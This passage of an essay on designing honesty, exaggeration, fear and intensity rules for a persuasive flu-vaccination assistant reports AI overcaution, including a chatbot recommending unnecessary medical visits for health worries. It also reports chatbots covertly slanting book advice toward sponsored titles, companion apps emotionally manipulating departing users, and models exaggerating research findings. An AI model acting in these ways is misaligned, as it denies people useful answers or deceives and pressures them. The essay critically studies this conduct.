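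The score depends on which text counts as the source. Sumner and colleagues used the paper as the baseline, so repeating a paper's exaggerated claims in a press release did not count as exaggeration. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate the strength of claims in different parts of papers. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in abstracts than in discussion sections. A flu service that graded its messages against abstracts would therefore miss some exaggeration.

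Sumner and colleagues needed three to four hours to grade each press release by hand, along with its paper and news stories. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, tried to automate the grading, using a four-level version of the scale. If *t* is the level of the press release's claim and *s* the level of the source's, the release downplays the finding when *t* < *s*, matches it when *t* = *s* and exaggerates it when *t* > *s*. In their 663 expert-graded pairs, 113 releases downplayed the finding, 406 matched it and 144 exaggerated it. Their best system graded each sentence separately and then compared the levels. It scored 61 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Current models are far more capable, but comparing *t* with *s* still works as a definition of exaggeration.

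The flu assistant needs more than one scale, because "The vaccine lowers your risk" and "Have the vaccine and you will not get flu" both state a cause and so are both on level 7. The service would need to grade each claim separately for causation, the size of the effect, the people it applies to and how certain it is. A message exaggerates if it goes beyond its source on any of these.

### Language models that overgeneralise

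A model can exaggerate without being trained on bookings. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The paper checked whether the summaries changed a specific group to a whole category, the past tense to the present, or a finding to a recommendation. In one case, a trial had found that certain doses of a diabetes drug beat a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, most of whom were also on other treatment. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

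ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt, while the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in those by medical experts. Calling this "nearly five times more likely" is a little too strong, because a ratio of odds is larger than the ratio of frequencies when the outcome is common, as it was here.

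In one study, telling models not to introduce inaccuracies backfired and roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. But in the experiment by Giannouris and colleagues, an instruction not to omit, soften or amplify any fact reduced slanted wording. Naming the specific fault may work better than asking for accuracy in general, but the two studies used different models and tasks.

A broad generalisation can be true. Peters and Chin-Yee tested whether summaries went beyond the original text, not whether the broader claim was true. A judge model that copied their method would flag "the vaccine lowers the risk of flu" when the source was a single trial, even if many other trials supported it. The judge should therefore compare messages with all the relevant evidence. A judge model may also be too lenient, since *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated general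 scientific conclusions more highly than either laypeople or experts did.

More recent systems still overstate their conclusions. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven systems that search for documents and write reports. For each conclusion in a report, one AI agent collected supporting evidence from the cited documents, and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). Singha Roy and colleagues count a score of 3 or more as materially overstated. Depending on the set of questions, 23 to 32% of conclusions by two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 3 or more, compared with 45 to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

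One likely cause is that the systems open few of the documents they cite. One GPT-5.6 version opened 19% of them, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for the GPT version and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Either step alone had a much smaller effect. The flu assistant should therefore receive each approved claim together with its evidence and limitations.

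Automatic scores are useful but imprecise. A person who graded the same conclusions agreed with only 62% of the judge's ratings of 3 or more, although two people also disagreed with each other fairly often. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used a finer scale, from 0 to 1, for machine-learning papers. In a demonstration that kept the evidence fixed and changed only the wording of a claim, a version with "our observations suggest" scored 0.1 and one with "we formally prove" scored 0.85. A judge model can probably catch differences that large, but it is less reliable on small ones.

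### How the book chatbots slanted their advice

The bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues shows how a model exaggerates when asked to sell. About 400 readers used each of the experiment's five versions. The researchers assigned each chatbot user to one of five models, which were about equally persuasive. Even when they told the persuasive chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7% of its readers chose a sponsored book, nearly twice the share on the search page.

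Readers also had to name the books the system had promoted. Their detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero. The score averaged 17.9% with the persuasive chatbot and 9.5% when the chatbot hid its intent. Even readers who had seen a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book averaged 35.1%.

To identify the persuasive chatbot's strategies, the researchers had three language models label every book description, and counted a strategy only when all three agreed. The table gives the percentage-point difference between how often each strategy appeared for sponsored books and for the others. The last column is an interpretation.

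| Strategy | Difference | Rule that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional language beyond what the catalogue entry warranted | +96 | A limit on the strength of claims |
| Linking the book to the reader's own tastes | +65 | None, if the link is genuine |
| Plausible praise that the catalogue could not confirm | +43 | Evidence before the claim |
| Popularity as a reason to read it | +33 | Evidence before the claim, if the popularity is unproven |
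| Demonstrably false claims | +3 | A ban on falsehood |
| Caveats and warnings | −55 | A rule against understating the alternatives |
| Flat, minimal description | −42 | A rule against understating the alternatives |

A rule that bans only false claims would miss most of this slant. Requiring evidence for claims in advance, as US advertising law does, would also cover the unconfirmed praise, but not a true description full of superlatives.

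A ban on superlatives would also miss a lot. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had made the alternatives less appealing, by adding warnings or describing them flatly. Superlatives did not predict choices, perhaps because nearly every sponsored book got them, leaving few books without them for comparison. The models chose their own strategies in each conversation, so these correlations don't prove that making the alternatives less appealing caused the choices. Still, they are a good reason to enforce both directions of Wright and Augenstein's comparison, because an assistant can make one option look better than it is by exaggerating its merits or by downplaying everything else.

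### Should an assistant be allowed puffery?

Advertising law tolerates some exaggeration under the name *puffery*, which means sales talk that is too vague or too obviously exaggerated for a reasonable buyer to rely on. The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) says that the agency generally won't pursue claims that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. JD Supra's *Puff … Puff … Sue?* quotes a US appeals court that put "perfect", "amazing" and "excellent" in this category.

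In *On Puffery* (2019), the legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet argues that courts usually justify tolerating puffery by assuming, without evidence, that buyers ignore it. Her best example is the sugar company C&H. In 1977 the FTC ordered it not to call its sugar superior without proof. In 1995 the company got the order changed because it was losing out to competitors who were free to make vague boasts. If C&H needed puffery to compete, puffery must have been affecting buyers. Tushnet thinks the better reason for tolerating it is that courts cannot judge whether some claims are true.

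There are decent arguments for giving a conversational assistant the same latitude. People often use warm, imprecise language, and an assistant that could not call a novel "gripping" would be tiresome to talk to. Nobody can place "gripping" on a scale of evidence, so a judge model would have to guess, and some of its guesses would block harmless messages. A company that banned such words on its own might also end up in C&H's position.

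The case for puffery assumes that people know they are hearing a sales pitch, but most of Salvi and colleagues' readers noticed no bias. A reader who asks a chatbot which book is best will probably take "this one is extraordinary" as advice. Vagueness is also less excusable in a conversation than on a poster, because the customer can ask what "best" means and the assistant can be required to answer. Tushnet's justification concerns what a court can decide, but an operator can forbid words that no court would rule on.

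People can also read specific claims into vague words. Tushnet cites FTC research on labels such as "green" and "eco-friendly", in which 61% of people took the labels to mean that the product contained recycled materials and 27% that it did no environmental harm. The FTC advised companies not to use such claims without qualification. A health service could run the same kind of survey on "safe" or "strong protection".

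A rule against exaggeration should depend on what the assistant is talking about. A bookseller's assistant could reasonably praise a novel's style, provided it is equally generous to books that nobody has paid it to promote. The flu assistant has much less excuse, because it mostly talks about risks and benefits that someone has measured. Similarly, the FTC rarely pursues claims about taste or smell, but presumes that health claims matter to buyers. It also judges a message by its effect on the people the message targets, and warns that the terminally ill may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure.

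### An exaggeration clause for the flu assistant

The service could add these rules to its truth clause:

1. Each approved claim comes with the strongest wording its evidence supports and the group and period it covers. The assistant must not use stronger wording or apply the claim to anyone else.
2. The assistant gives a relative reduction in risk only together with the risks with and without the vaccine. It describes benefits and side effects in the same form.
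3. The assistant uses no superlatives or intensifiers about the vaccine, the danger of flu or the person's need to act, unless the approved wording contains them. Ordinary politeness is fine.
4. Any statement about how many appointments are left must match the booking system and cover at least the next seven days (an illustrative period).
5. The assistant must not understate side effects or other ways of getting vaccinated.

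The message "The vaccine is your best protection this winter. It cuts your risk of flu by 40%, and appointments are going fast" might pass a check for false statements if the 40% is correct and people are booking quickly. Under the clause, "best protection" fails item 3 unless the doctors have evidence comparing the vaccine with other precautions and have approved the phrase. The 40% fails item 2 because the message omits the starting risk, and "appointments are going fast" fails item 4 if there are plenty of appointments later in the week.

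The judge model will sometimes flag acceptable wording, so blocking every flagged message would leave some people without an answer. The service could instead replace the flagged sentence with the approved wording, so that a mistaken flag would only make the message less lively.

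## Writing a rule for fear and other emotional pressure

A message can satisfy both the truth clause and the exaggeration clause and still frighten someone badly. Flu kills people, and if a transplant patient asks the assistant about her own risk, an honest answer will be alarming. A rule on fear has to allow that answer but stop the assistant from frightening people just to get them to book.

### How a threat is supposed to persuade

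The best-known account of how fear appeals work is the *extended parallel process model*, which the communication scholar Kim Witte set out in 1992. In her model, people who meet a threatening message first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems slight, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and ask whether they can do anything about it. Their answer depends on *response efficacy*, the belief that the recommended action works, and on *self-efficacy*, the belief that they can carry it out.

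People try to control a danger when they think they can act on it, for example by booking a vaccination. If they think they can't, they try to control their fear instead, by denying the risk, avoiding the subject or getting annoyed with whoever raised it.

Suppose the flu assistant texts a man who is afraid of needles to say that flu could put him in hospital. If he doubts he could sit through the injection, deleting the text is the quickest way to feel better. This would count as a failure for an assistant trained only on bookings, and the assistant might learn to send something more frightening. On Witte's account, that is the wrong response.

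### Whether fear appeals work

The largest test of such theories is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of experiments on 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a milder message or none. On average, the fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations towards what the message recommended.

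Efficacy information about doubled the effect of fear appeals, from 0.21 to 0.43. The effect was also 0.21 for habits, such as regular exercise, and 0.43 for one-off actions, such as getting vaccinated. It was slightly larger in audiences with more women. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals backfired.

In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, strong fear did no better on average than moderate fear (a difference of −0.05). But individual results ranged from −2.58 to 1.06, so extra fear may help or hurt a good deal in particular cases.

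One of the researchers, Dolores Albarracín, said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change", though she added that it was no panacea. Doubling seems too strong, since by a standard conversion 0.29 standard deviations multiplies the odds of acting by about 1.7. If 20 in 100 people would have acted anyway (an illustrative figure), about 30 in 100 would act after a fear appeal.

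Other psychologists doubt even that. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did, and six qualified. In those six, a threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, and then by 0.31 standard deviations. Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, concluded that the research does not support fear appeals, which they think work only in "specific, rare circumstances". They argued that people who doubt they can act become defensive when threatened.

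White and Albarracín replied that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018), in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting*, pointed to evidence that frightening pictures on cigarette packs reduce smoking even without an efficacy message. But they agreed with Kok and colleagues that a threat should come with an efficacy message whenever possible.

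Much of this disagreement is about which evidence counts. Six studies are very few, but the larger collection mostly compares messages from different experiments, and those with efficacy information may have differed from the rest in other ways. The two camps also measure slightly different things, because readers may already have the efficacy information that a message leaves out. A threat alone may be enough for a smoker who is sure he could quit, but it may only frighten someone who has tried five times and failed.

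Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, looked more closely at what the efficacy information contained. They pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 people and found an average effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour. Fear appeals that said the recommended action works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that didn't. Reassuring people that they could carry out the action made no clear difference. However, only one experiment had varied the two kinds of information separately, so this doesn't show that a health service's help with booking is useless. The service's patients may also react differently from the people in these experiments, since about half the samples consisted of 18- to 22-year-olds and only a tenth consisted of people over 40.

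*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024), a systematic review of 54 articles, reports that fear appeals generally improved attitudes to vaccination and intentions to get vaccinated. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found no difference in tetanus vaccination rates.

A fear appeal that works on average can also backfire on some people. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. According to *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, a review of the psychology of vaccination, defensive reactions may be most common among the people at greatest risk, the same people a flu service most wants to reach.

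### What the dispute implies for a ban

Neither camp gives a health service much reason to forbid every mention of danger, and the critics' own data are evidence against such a ban. In the six studies that Peters and colleagues accepted, efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high, and then by 0.71 standard deviations. Someone who thinks flu is just a bad cold has little reason to care that a vaccine prevents it.

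The evidence supports a ban on threats that come without a useful action. According to Kok and colleagues, such messages achieve nothing or make people defensive, while Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that they still work, but only about half as well as threats paired with one. The service can therefore adopt this rule without deciding who is right. It can probably also limit how frightening a message is without losing many bookings, since strong fear was on average no more persuasive than moderate fear.

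Leaving death out of unrequested messages should also do little to reduce their persuasiveness. The word appeared in the fear appeals of 89 of the 248 samples, and those appeals were not consistently more persuasive.

### The difference between warning and frightening

A fear appeal can be effective and still be wrong. *Appeal to fear in health care* analyses fear appeals as arguments of the form "X is something to fear, so do Y to prevent X". Both "Smoking kills, so quit" and "Vaccines cause autism, so don't vaccinate your child" have this form, but the first is sound because its facts are true, while the second is a fallacy because the fear has no basis in fact.

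The argument also requires that Y prevents X, so efficacy information does more than make a fear appeal persuasive. Without it, a frightened reader has no reason to book.

Stating only true facts is still not enough, because the intensive-care story was true but gave the frightened widower no idea how often such things happen. To warn someone, the assistant describes a danger that person really faces, conveys roughly how big it is, and offers a way to reduce it. The assistant is frightening someone if it produces more fear than stating those facts plainly would.

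That extra fear is a burden, and most of the people who bear it get nothing in return. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, the messages raised it by one standard deviation, more than three times their average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. In the illustrative example above, all 100 people read the frightening message, but only ten acted because of it. In 2022, Dorison and colleagues reported experiments in 84 countries in which COVID-19 messages that emphasised losses increased anxiety with little or no benefit.

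How much emotional pressure is fair depends partly on consent. Someone who asks "How dangerous is flu for me?" has invited the answer, unlike someone who receives an unexpected text at breakfast. The assistant also can't see who is reading. The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerability probably wouldn't cover bereavement, so the service has to write its own rule to protect people like the widower.

Under the UK's advertising code, which the Advertising Standards Authority enforces, advertisers must not cause fear or distress without a justifiable reason, and even justified fear must not be excessive. In 2007 the authority upheld complaints about government anti-smoking posters that showed smokers with fish hooks through their mouths, because the posters were likely to frighten children. Preventing smoking is a strong reason to use fear, but the authority still considered who would see the posters.

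### Companion chatbots and the moment of goodbye

Fear is only one of the emotions a system can use. Companion chatbots often pressure users who try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) measured how often six popular apps do this. For each app, a language model played the user 200 times, each time exchanging four messages with the companion and then saying goodbye.

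Five of the apps answered 37.4% of these goodbyes with emotional manipulation, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. The manipulative replies included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, suggestions that the companion would suffer without the user, and hints about something the user would miss by leaving.

In an experiment to test whether this works, 1,161 US adults talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six fixed replies, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

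| Reply to the goodbye | Average further messages | Average extra seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint: the chatbot describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to respond: a complaint that it never got an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
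| Neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 |

Curiosity helped explain the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. Guilt didn't either, perhaps because 15 minutes is too short for anyone to feel responsible for a chatbot. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three quarters of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite, even when the chatbot had written that it was grabbing their arm.

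The experiment probably overstates how much of the effect was emotional, because every reply except the polite farewell invited a response. A neutral question, such as whether the user wanted a reminder tomorrow, might also have kept some people talking, but no group received one.

A rule that lists forbidden emotions fits these results poorly. A ban on guilt would prohibit "I exist solely for you", which kept people for the least time of the five, but allow "one more thing", which kept them the longest. Complaints may also fail to expose that tactic. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells made people more inclined to abandon an app and criticise it to others, with needy and coercive language having the strongest effect.

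A rule about when the assistant may appeal to emotion is easier to check. For the flu assistant, the equivalent of goodbye is "no thanks" or "I'll think about it". The service could forbid the assistant from making any further emotional appeal in its reply. A judge model would then only have to recognise a refusal and check that the assistant accepted it.

### Caution that feeds anxiety

Making an assistant more cautious to avoid frightening people, so that it sends anyone with a concern to a doctor, can also frighten them. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that overcautious health answers harm people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, because such answers present a remote possibility as something to act on. These people may then repeatedly check themselves for symptoms, have unnecessary tests or avoid clinics for fear of infection.

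Guo and colleagues put 21 health worries to three chatbots in August 2025. In one, someone asked about rabies because a dog had passed close to them and they weren't sure whether it had touched them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash advised contacting medical authorities right away, though the risk was almost zero. ChatGPT and the Chinese model Qwen described the risk as very low. Overall, Gemini recommended unnecessary medical visits in 52% of its answers, compared with 19% for ChatGPT and none for Qwen.

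This study demonstrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is. Two of the researchers, who have or have had obsessive-compulsive disorder, supplied the questions, and one of them then classified the answers. A second person rated ten answers and often disagreed with the first. Newer models have since replaced the ones the study tested.

One could object that a missed emergency is much worse than a wasted appointment. Guo and colleagues answer that a system can avoid both by reasoning more carefully about the person's situation. That seems right when the system has the relevant facts, but in a short exchange of texts it may not, and some extra caution is then reasonable. But the flu service's doctors can decide in advance which symptoms after a vaccination need urgent care and which are normal, and the assistant then has no reason to add "see a doctor if you are worried" to every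 answer about a sore arm.

### Testing a ban and a conditional rule

The designers are choosing between two rules. A total ban would prevent the assistant from mentioning any threat from flu. A conditional rule would let the assistant mention a threat if it states the probability accurately, uses proportionate language and offers an action that works.

Suppose a transplant patient asks how dangerous flu is for her, and the assistant replies (all figures are illustrative):

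> "Flu is riskier for you than for most people. Out of 100 transplant patients who catch it, about 20 need hospital treatment and two die. The vaccine lowers your risk, although it protects you less well than it protects other people. You can book here, or speak to your transplant team first."

The answer is true, and it's bound to frighten her. It's also what she asked for.

| Message | Total ban | Conditional rule |
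|---|---|---|
| The answer to the transplant patient | Blocked | Allowed |
| "Two in 100 transplant patients who catch flu die. Think of your children and book tonight." | Blocked | Blocked, because it applies pressure and omits whether the vaccine helps |
| The intensive-care story, sent to the widower | Blocked, if the checker recognises a story as a threat | Blocked, because it gives no probability |
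| "Before you go, there's one more thing you should know" | Allowed | Allowed |

Under the total ban, the assistant would have to evade the transplant patient's question or refer her to a doctor without explaining why, which may worry her more than the figures would. A narrower ban on threats in unrequested messages would let it answer, but would also prevent the service from alerting patients who don't know they are at higher risk. Neither ban stops the "one more thing" message, so refusals need a separate rule.

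The ban is at least easier to check. A word search can find "die", but a judge model has to decide whether language is proportionate, and two reviewers may well disagree. The service can make this less subjective by testing its standard messages on volunteers. One group reads the message, another reads a plain list of the same facts, and both rate how afraid they feel from 0 to 100. If the first group's average is more than five points higher (an illustrative margin), the wording is adding fear beyond what the facts cause. With this test, nobody has to decide how frightened people ought to be, though healthy volunteers are a poor guide to how a transplant patient will feel.

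### A fear clause for the flu assistant

The service could adopt the conditional rule, with additions for vulnerable people, refusals and excessive caution:

1. The assistant mentions a danger only if it is real for the person or for a group they belong to, and gives its probability in the same message.
2. It describes the danger in wording that has passed the comparison with a plain list of facts. It doesn't send stories about individual patients or describe suffering unless the person asks.
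3. Every mention of a danger comes with an action that reduces it, an honest account of how well the action works, and a way to take it.
4. The assistant never uses what someone has disclosed about grief, guilt, fear or mental health to choose or word an appeal. It may use this information to offer practical help.
5. When someone declines or ends the conversation, the assistant accepts this in one message. That message contains no appeal, no question and no hint of something left unsaid.
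6. Items 1 to 3 also apply to side effects. The assistant recommends urgent care only for symptoms on the doctors' list.

The service will sometimes lose a booking because of item 5, since a few people who say "no thanks" would have changed their minds if the assistant had asked why. The service could ask about objections before anyone has refused.

Under item 4, the assistant can still respond to the widower's fear of hospitals by offering him an appointment at a pharmacy. In Witte's terms, the offer strengthens his belief that he can act, and it does not add to his fear.

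## Setting a ceiling on how hard the system may push

The clauses on truth, exaggeration and fear apply only to the content of a message. The flu assistant could obey them and still text someone every day until she books, or answer a mild doubt with thirty accurate claims. An intensity ceiling should prevent this, but the service first has to decide what to measure.

### Five things to measure

| Measure | How to measure it | What a ceiling would have stopped | How a system could obey it and still push hard |
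|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of language | Count words such as "completely" and "totally" | The book chatbots' superlatives | Present the same one-sided facts calmly |
| Claims per exchange | Have a judge model count checkable claims | A chatbot that swamps people with evidence | Keep the most alarming claims and drop the caveats |
| Number and timing of contacts | Read the message log | A reminder every day until someone books | Send fewer but more effective messages |
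| Use of personal data | List what the system may read about a person | Choosing a story because a widower mentioned his wife | Work out the same facts from how someone writes |
| Belief shift | Ask the same question before and after | The exaggerated account that moved someone from 10 to 90 | Win the booking without changing the belief |

A limit on belief shift caps how much a person's beliefs change. The other ceilings restrict what the system does, so they are easier to enforce but less certain to help. A ceiling binds only if it makes the system less persuasive, and is otherwise cosmetic.

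### What made chatbots more persuasive

The best evidence on which ceilings would actually restrict a system comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. In three experiments, 19 language models argued for stances on 707 political issues in conversations with UK adults. The 76,977 participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4o then extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the transcripts, and a version with web search rated their accuracy. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

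Post-training (further training after a model has learned its basic abilities) made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Personalisation and model size mattered less.

| Change | Average gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Post-training open models with a reward model | 2.3 points, on a base of 7.3 |
| Instructing models to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points, on a base of 8.3 |
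| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 points |
| Personalising the argument | 0.4 points, on a base of 8.5 |

The reward model was a second language model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict belief change. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. An operator that cared only about outcomes would do much the same. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, at least as large as the effect of one version of the much bigger GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most persuasive conversations had no clear effect.

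The changes that increased persuasion most also led models to make more claims, and accuracy tended to fall. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. They also made 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate instead of 16%.

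The inaccurate claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. Telling one model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive.

These were political conversations, and health may differ. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports stronger effects for health topics than for politics after controlling for other study features, but it pooled few studies.

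### Which ceilings would bind

If these results carry over to flu, a ceiling on the number of claims should limit how persuasive the system is. Hackenburg and colleagues came close to testing such a ceiling in their later comparison of AI with elite debaters. They held some chatbots to roughly the length and speed of a debater's messages, so that replies averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds. Unconstrained chatbots averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. The limits cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and the persuasive effect by 4.2 points. This made the chatbots only as persuasive as coached debaters, who still moved opinion by almost ten points. Because the experiment limited length and speed together, it can't show which limit made the difference.

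Instructions alone did not keep the models to the word limit. Some wrote too much and others too little, so the researchers reset the requested length every day. If the goal is an average of *G* words, and a model has averaged *M* words over a share *p* of the planned conversations, the request for the rest is

(*G* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

Suppose the goal is 50 words and a model has averaged 60 by the halfway point. The researchers would then ask it for 40. This method controls the average but lets individual messages exceed the goal. An operator that wants a limit on every message needs ordinary software that counts the words and rejects anything too long.

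A ceiling on the number of claims should count only claims in favour of vaccination. Caveats are claims too, so if they counted, an assistant limited to five claims and rewarded for bookings would first drop any mention of side effects.

Limiting the personal data a system may use seems to do little to reduce its overall persuasiveness. *Levers* tested three ways of personalising arguments, giving models people's initial opinions and reasons, and sometimes details such as age, education and political party. None increased persuasion by more than one point. However, an average across political conversations is little guide to what a chatbot could do to a grieving man by using the fact that his wife died in hospital. The fear clause still has to forbid using such facts, even if the ban hardly reduces the assistant's overall persuasiveness.

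The evidence on strong language is mixed. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders tried to steer people towards right or wrong answers in a quiz. The researchers counted three kinds of words:

- hedges, such as "maybe" and "probably"
- boosters, such as "deeply"
- maximizers, which mark the extreme of a scale, such as "completely" and "totally".

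Only maximizers were associated with more people choosing the answer the persuader wanted, and Claude used them more than humans did. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that their chatbots used fewer maximizers and boosters than human persuaders and were still more persuasive. A system can evidently be very persuasive in moderate language, so counting these words would add little to the exaggeration clause, which already bans intensifiers.

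### Changing a belief and getting a booking

The flu service's main goal is bookings, and limits on what an assistant claims or how far it shifts beliefs may do little to restrain how it gets them. In the petition experiments of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the chatbots that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

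Of eight strategies, arguing from information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 21.2 for getting people to plan how they would act and 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from existing supporters.

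Many of the adults on the flu service's list probably resemble those existing supporters, since they think well of the vaccine but have never got round to booking. The assistant could press them hard without changing their beliefs, so a ceiling on belief shift would not limit that pressure. A limit on how often it may ask someone to book would do so more directly, although none of these experiments tested one. Signing a petition is much easier than going for an injection, so the results may not fully apply to vaccination.

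### Numerical limits already in use

Caps on the number of contacts are the only intensity ceilings established in law, and they were written for telephone calls. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) lets some callers make automated calls without prior consent, up to a fixed number. The FCC's *Limits on Exempted Calls Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2021) allows three artificial or prerecorded voice calls to a home line in any 30 days if the calls have no commercial purpose. The federal rules in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, allow one healthcare call a day and three a week to each patient's home line, and patients can opt out.

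A similar rule covers mobile phones. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims' *TCPA exemptions for healthcare companies*, a healthcare provider may call or text at most once a day and three times a week. Texts should generally be no longer than 160 characters and must not contain advertising.

These caps are generous. Three messages a week from October to March would come to about 78, while the flu service is considering three per winter. The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, wanted tighter limits for some callers, including one prerecorded call a year from each nonprofit organisation. The FCC also lets callers exceed the limits for home lines if they get the person's consent.

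No comparable number is established for the other four measures.

A cap on contacts probably restricts a system's influence more than it appears to, because the effects of a single conversation mostly fade within months, so lasting influence requires repeated contact. But it doesn't limit how much effect each contact has. Agrawal describes how Instagram got a higher click rate from fewer notifications by making them more varied. Some companies cap notifications for their own benefit, as LinkedIn did to stop people from leaving. Timing needs a separate rule, since one message sent when someone is anxious may have more effect than three sent at random times.

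### Penalising change in the person

Another approach is to limit how much the system changes people, whatever methods it uses. The most developed version concerns recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos to show someone. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) note that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. A system rewarded for long-term engagement therefore gets more reward by giving people the tastes that are easier to satisfy.

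In one method, designers train a model on records of past users before releasing a new recommender, to predict how it would change people's preferences. They then define *safe shifts*, which are changes they have reason to trust. Finally, they measure how far the predicted changes depart from the safe ones and penalise the system for the difference.

Write *u*ₜ for a person's preferences at time *t* under the recommender, *s*ₜ for the preferences they would have had under a safe shift, and *x*ₜ for the item they choose. The product *x*ₜ·*u*ₜ is the value of that item to someone with preferences *u*ₜ. The distance from the safe shift is the expected total of

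*x*ₜ·*u*ₜ − *x*ₜ·*s*ₜ

over all time steps. It is large when people enjoy what they are watching only because the system has changed their tastes.

Carroll and colleagues tried two baselines for *s*ₜ, the person's initial preferences and "natural" change, meaning how preferences would have developed without the recommender's influence. Ideally, the second baseline would describe someone who could see everything on offer and choose freely, but nobody can observe such a person, so the researchers substituted a user who gets random recommendations.

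They tested the method on simulated users. The table shows the total value of the items people chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender trained by reinforcement learning | Preferences people ended up with | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| With penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, people liked the recommendations they got, but those recommendations had no value by the standards of their original preferences. The penalty removed most of this problem and reduced engagement by about 30%. It worked nearly as well when the researchers trained the recommender on user behaviour predicted by a model that had learned from past records.

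The simulation favoured the method because the researchers designed it so that a recommender would benefit from changing people. Real users are more complicated, and the method needs an assumption about how preferences turn into choices. A list of safe shifts will never be complete, so the penalty also discourages harmless changes. A large enough gain in engagement can still outweigh the penalty.

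### Choosing a baseline for beliefs

The same idea gives a simple ceiling for the flu assistant. Let *b*₁ again be a person's answer after the exchange, *B* the baseline and *d* the permitted shift. The assistant stays within the ceiling if |*b*₁ − *B*| ≤ *d*.

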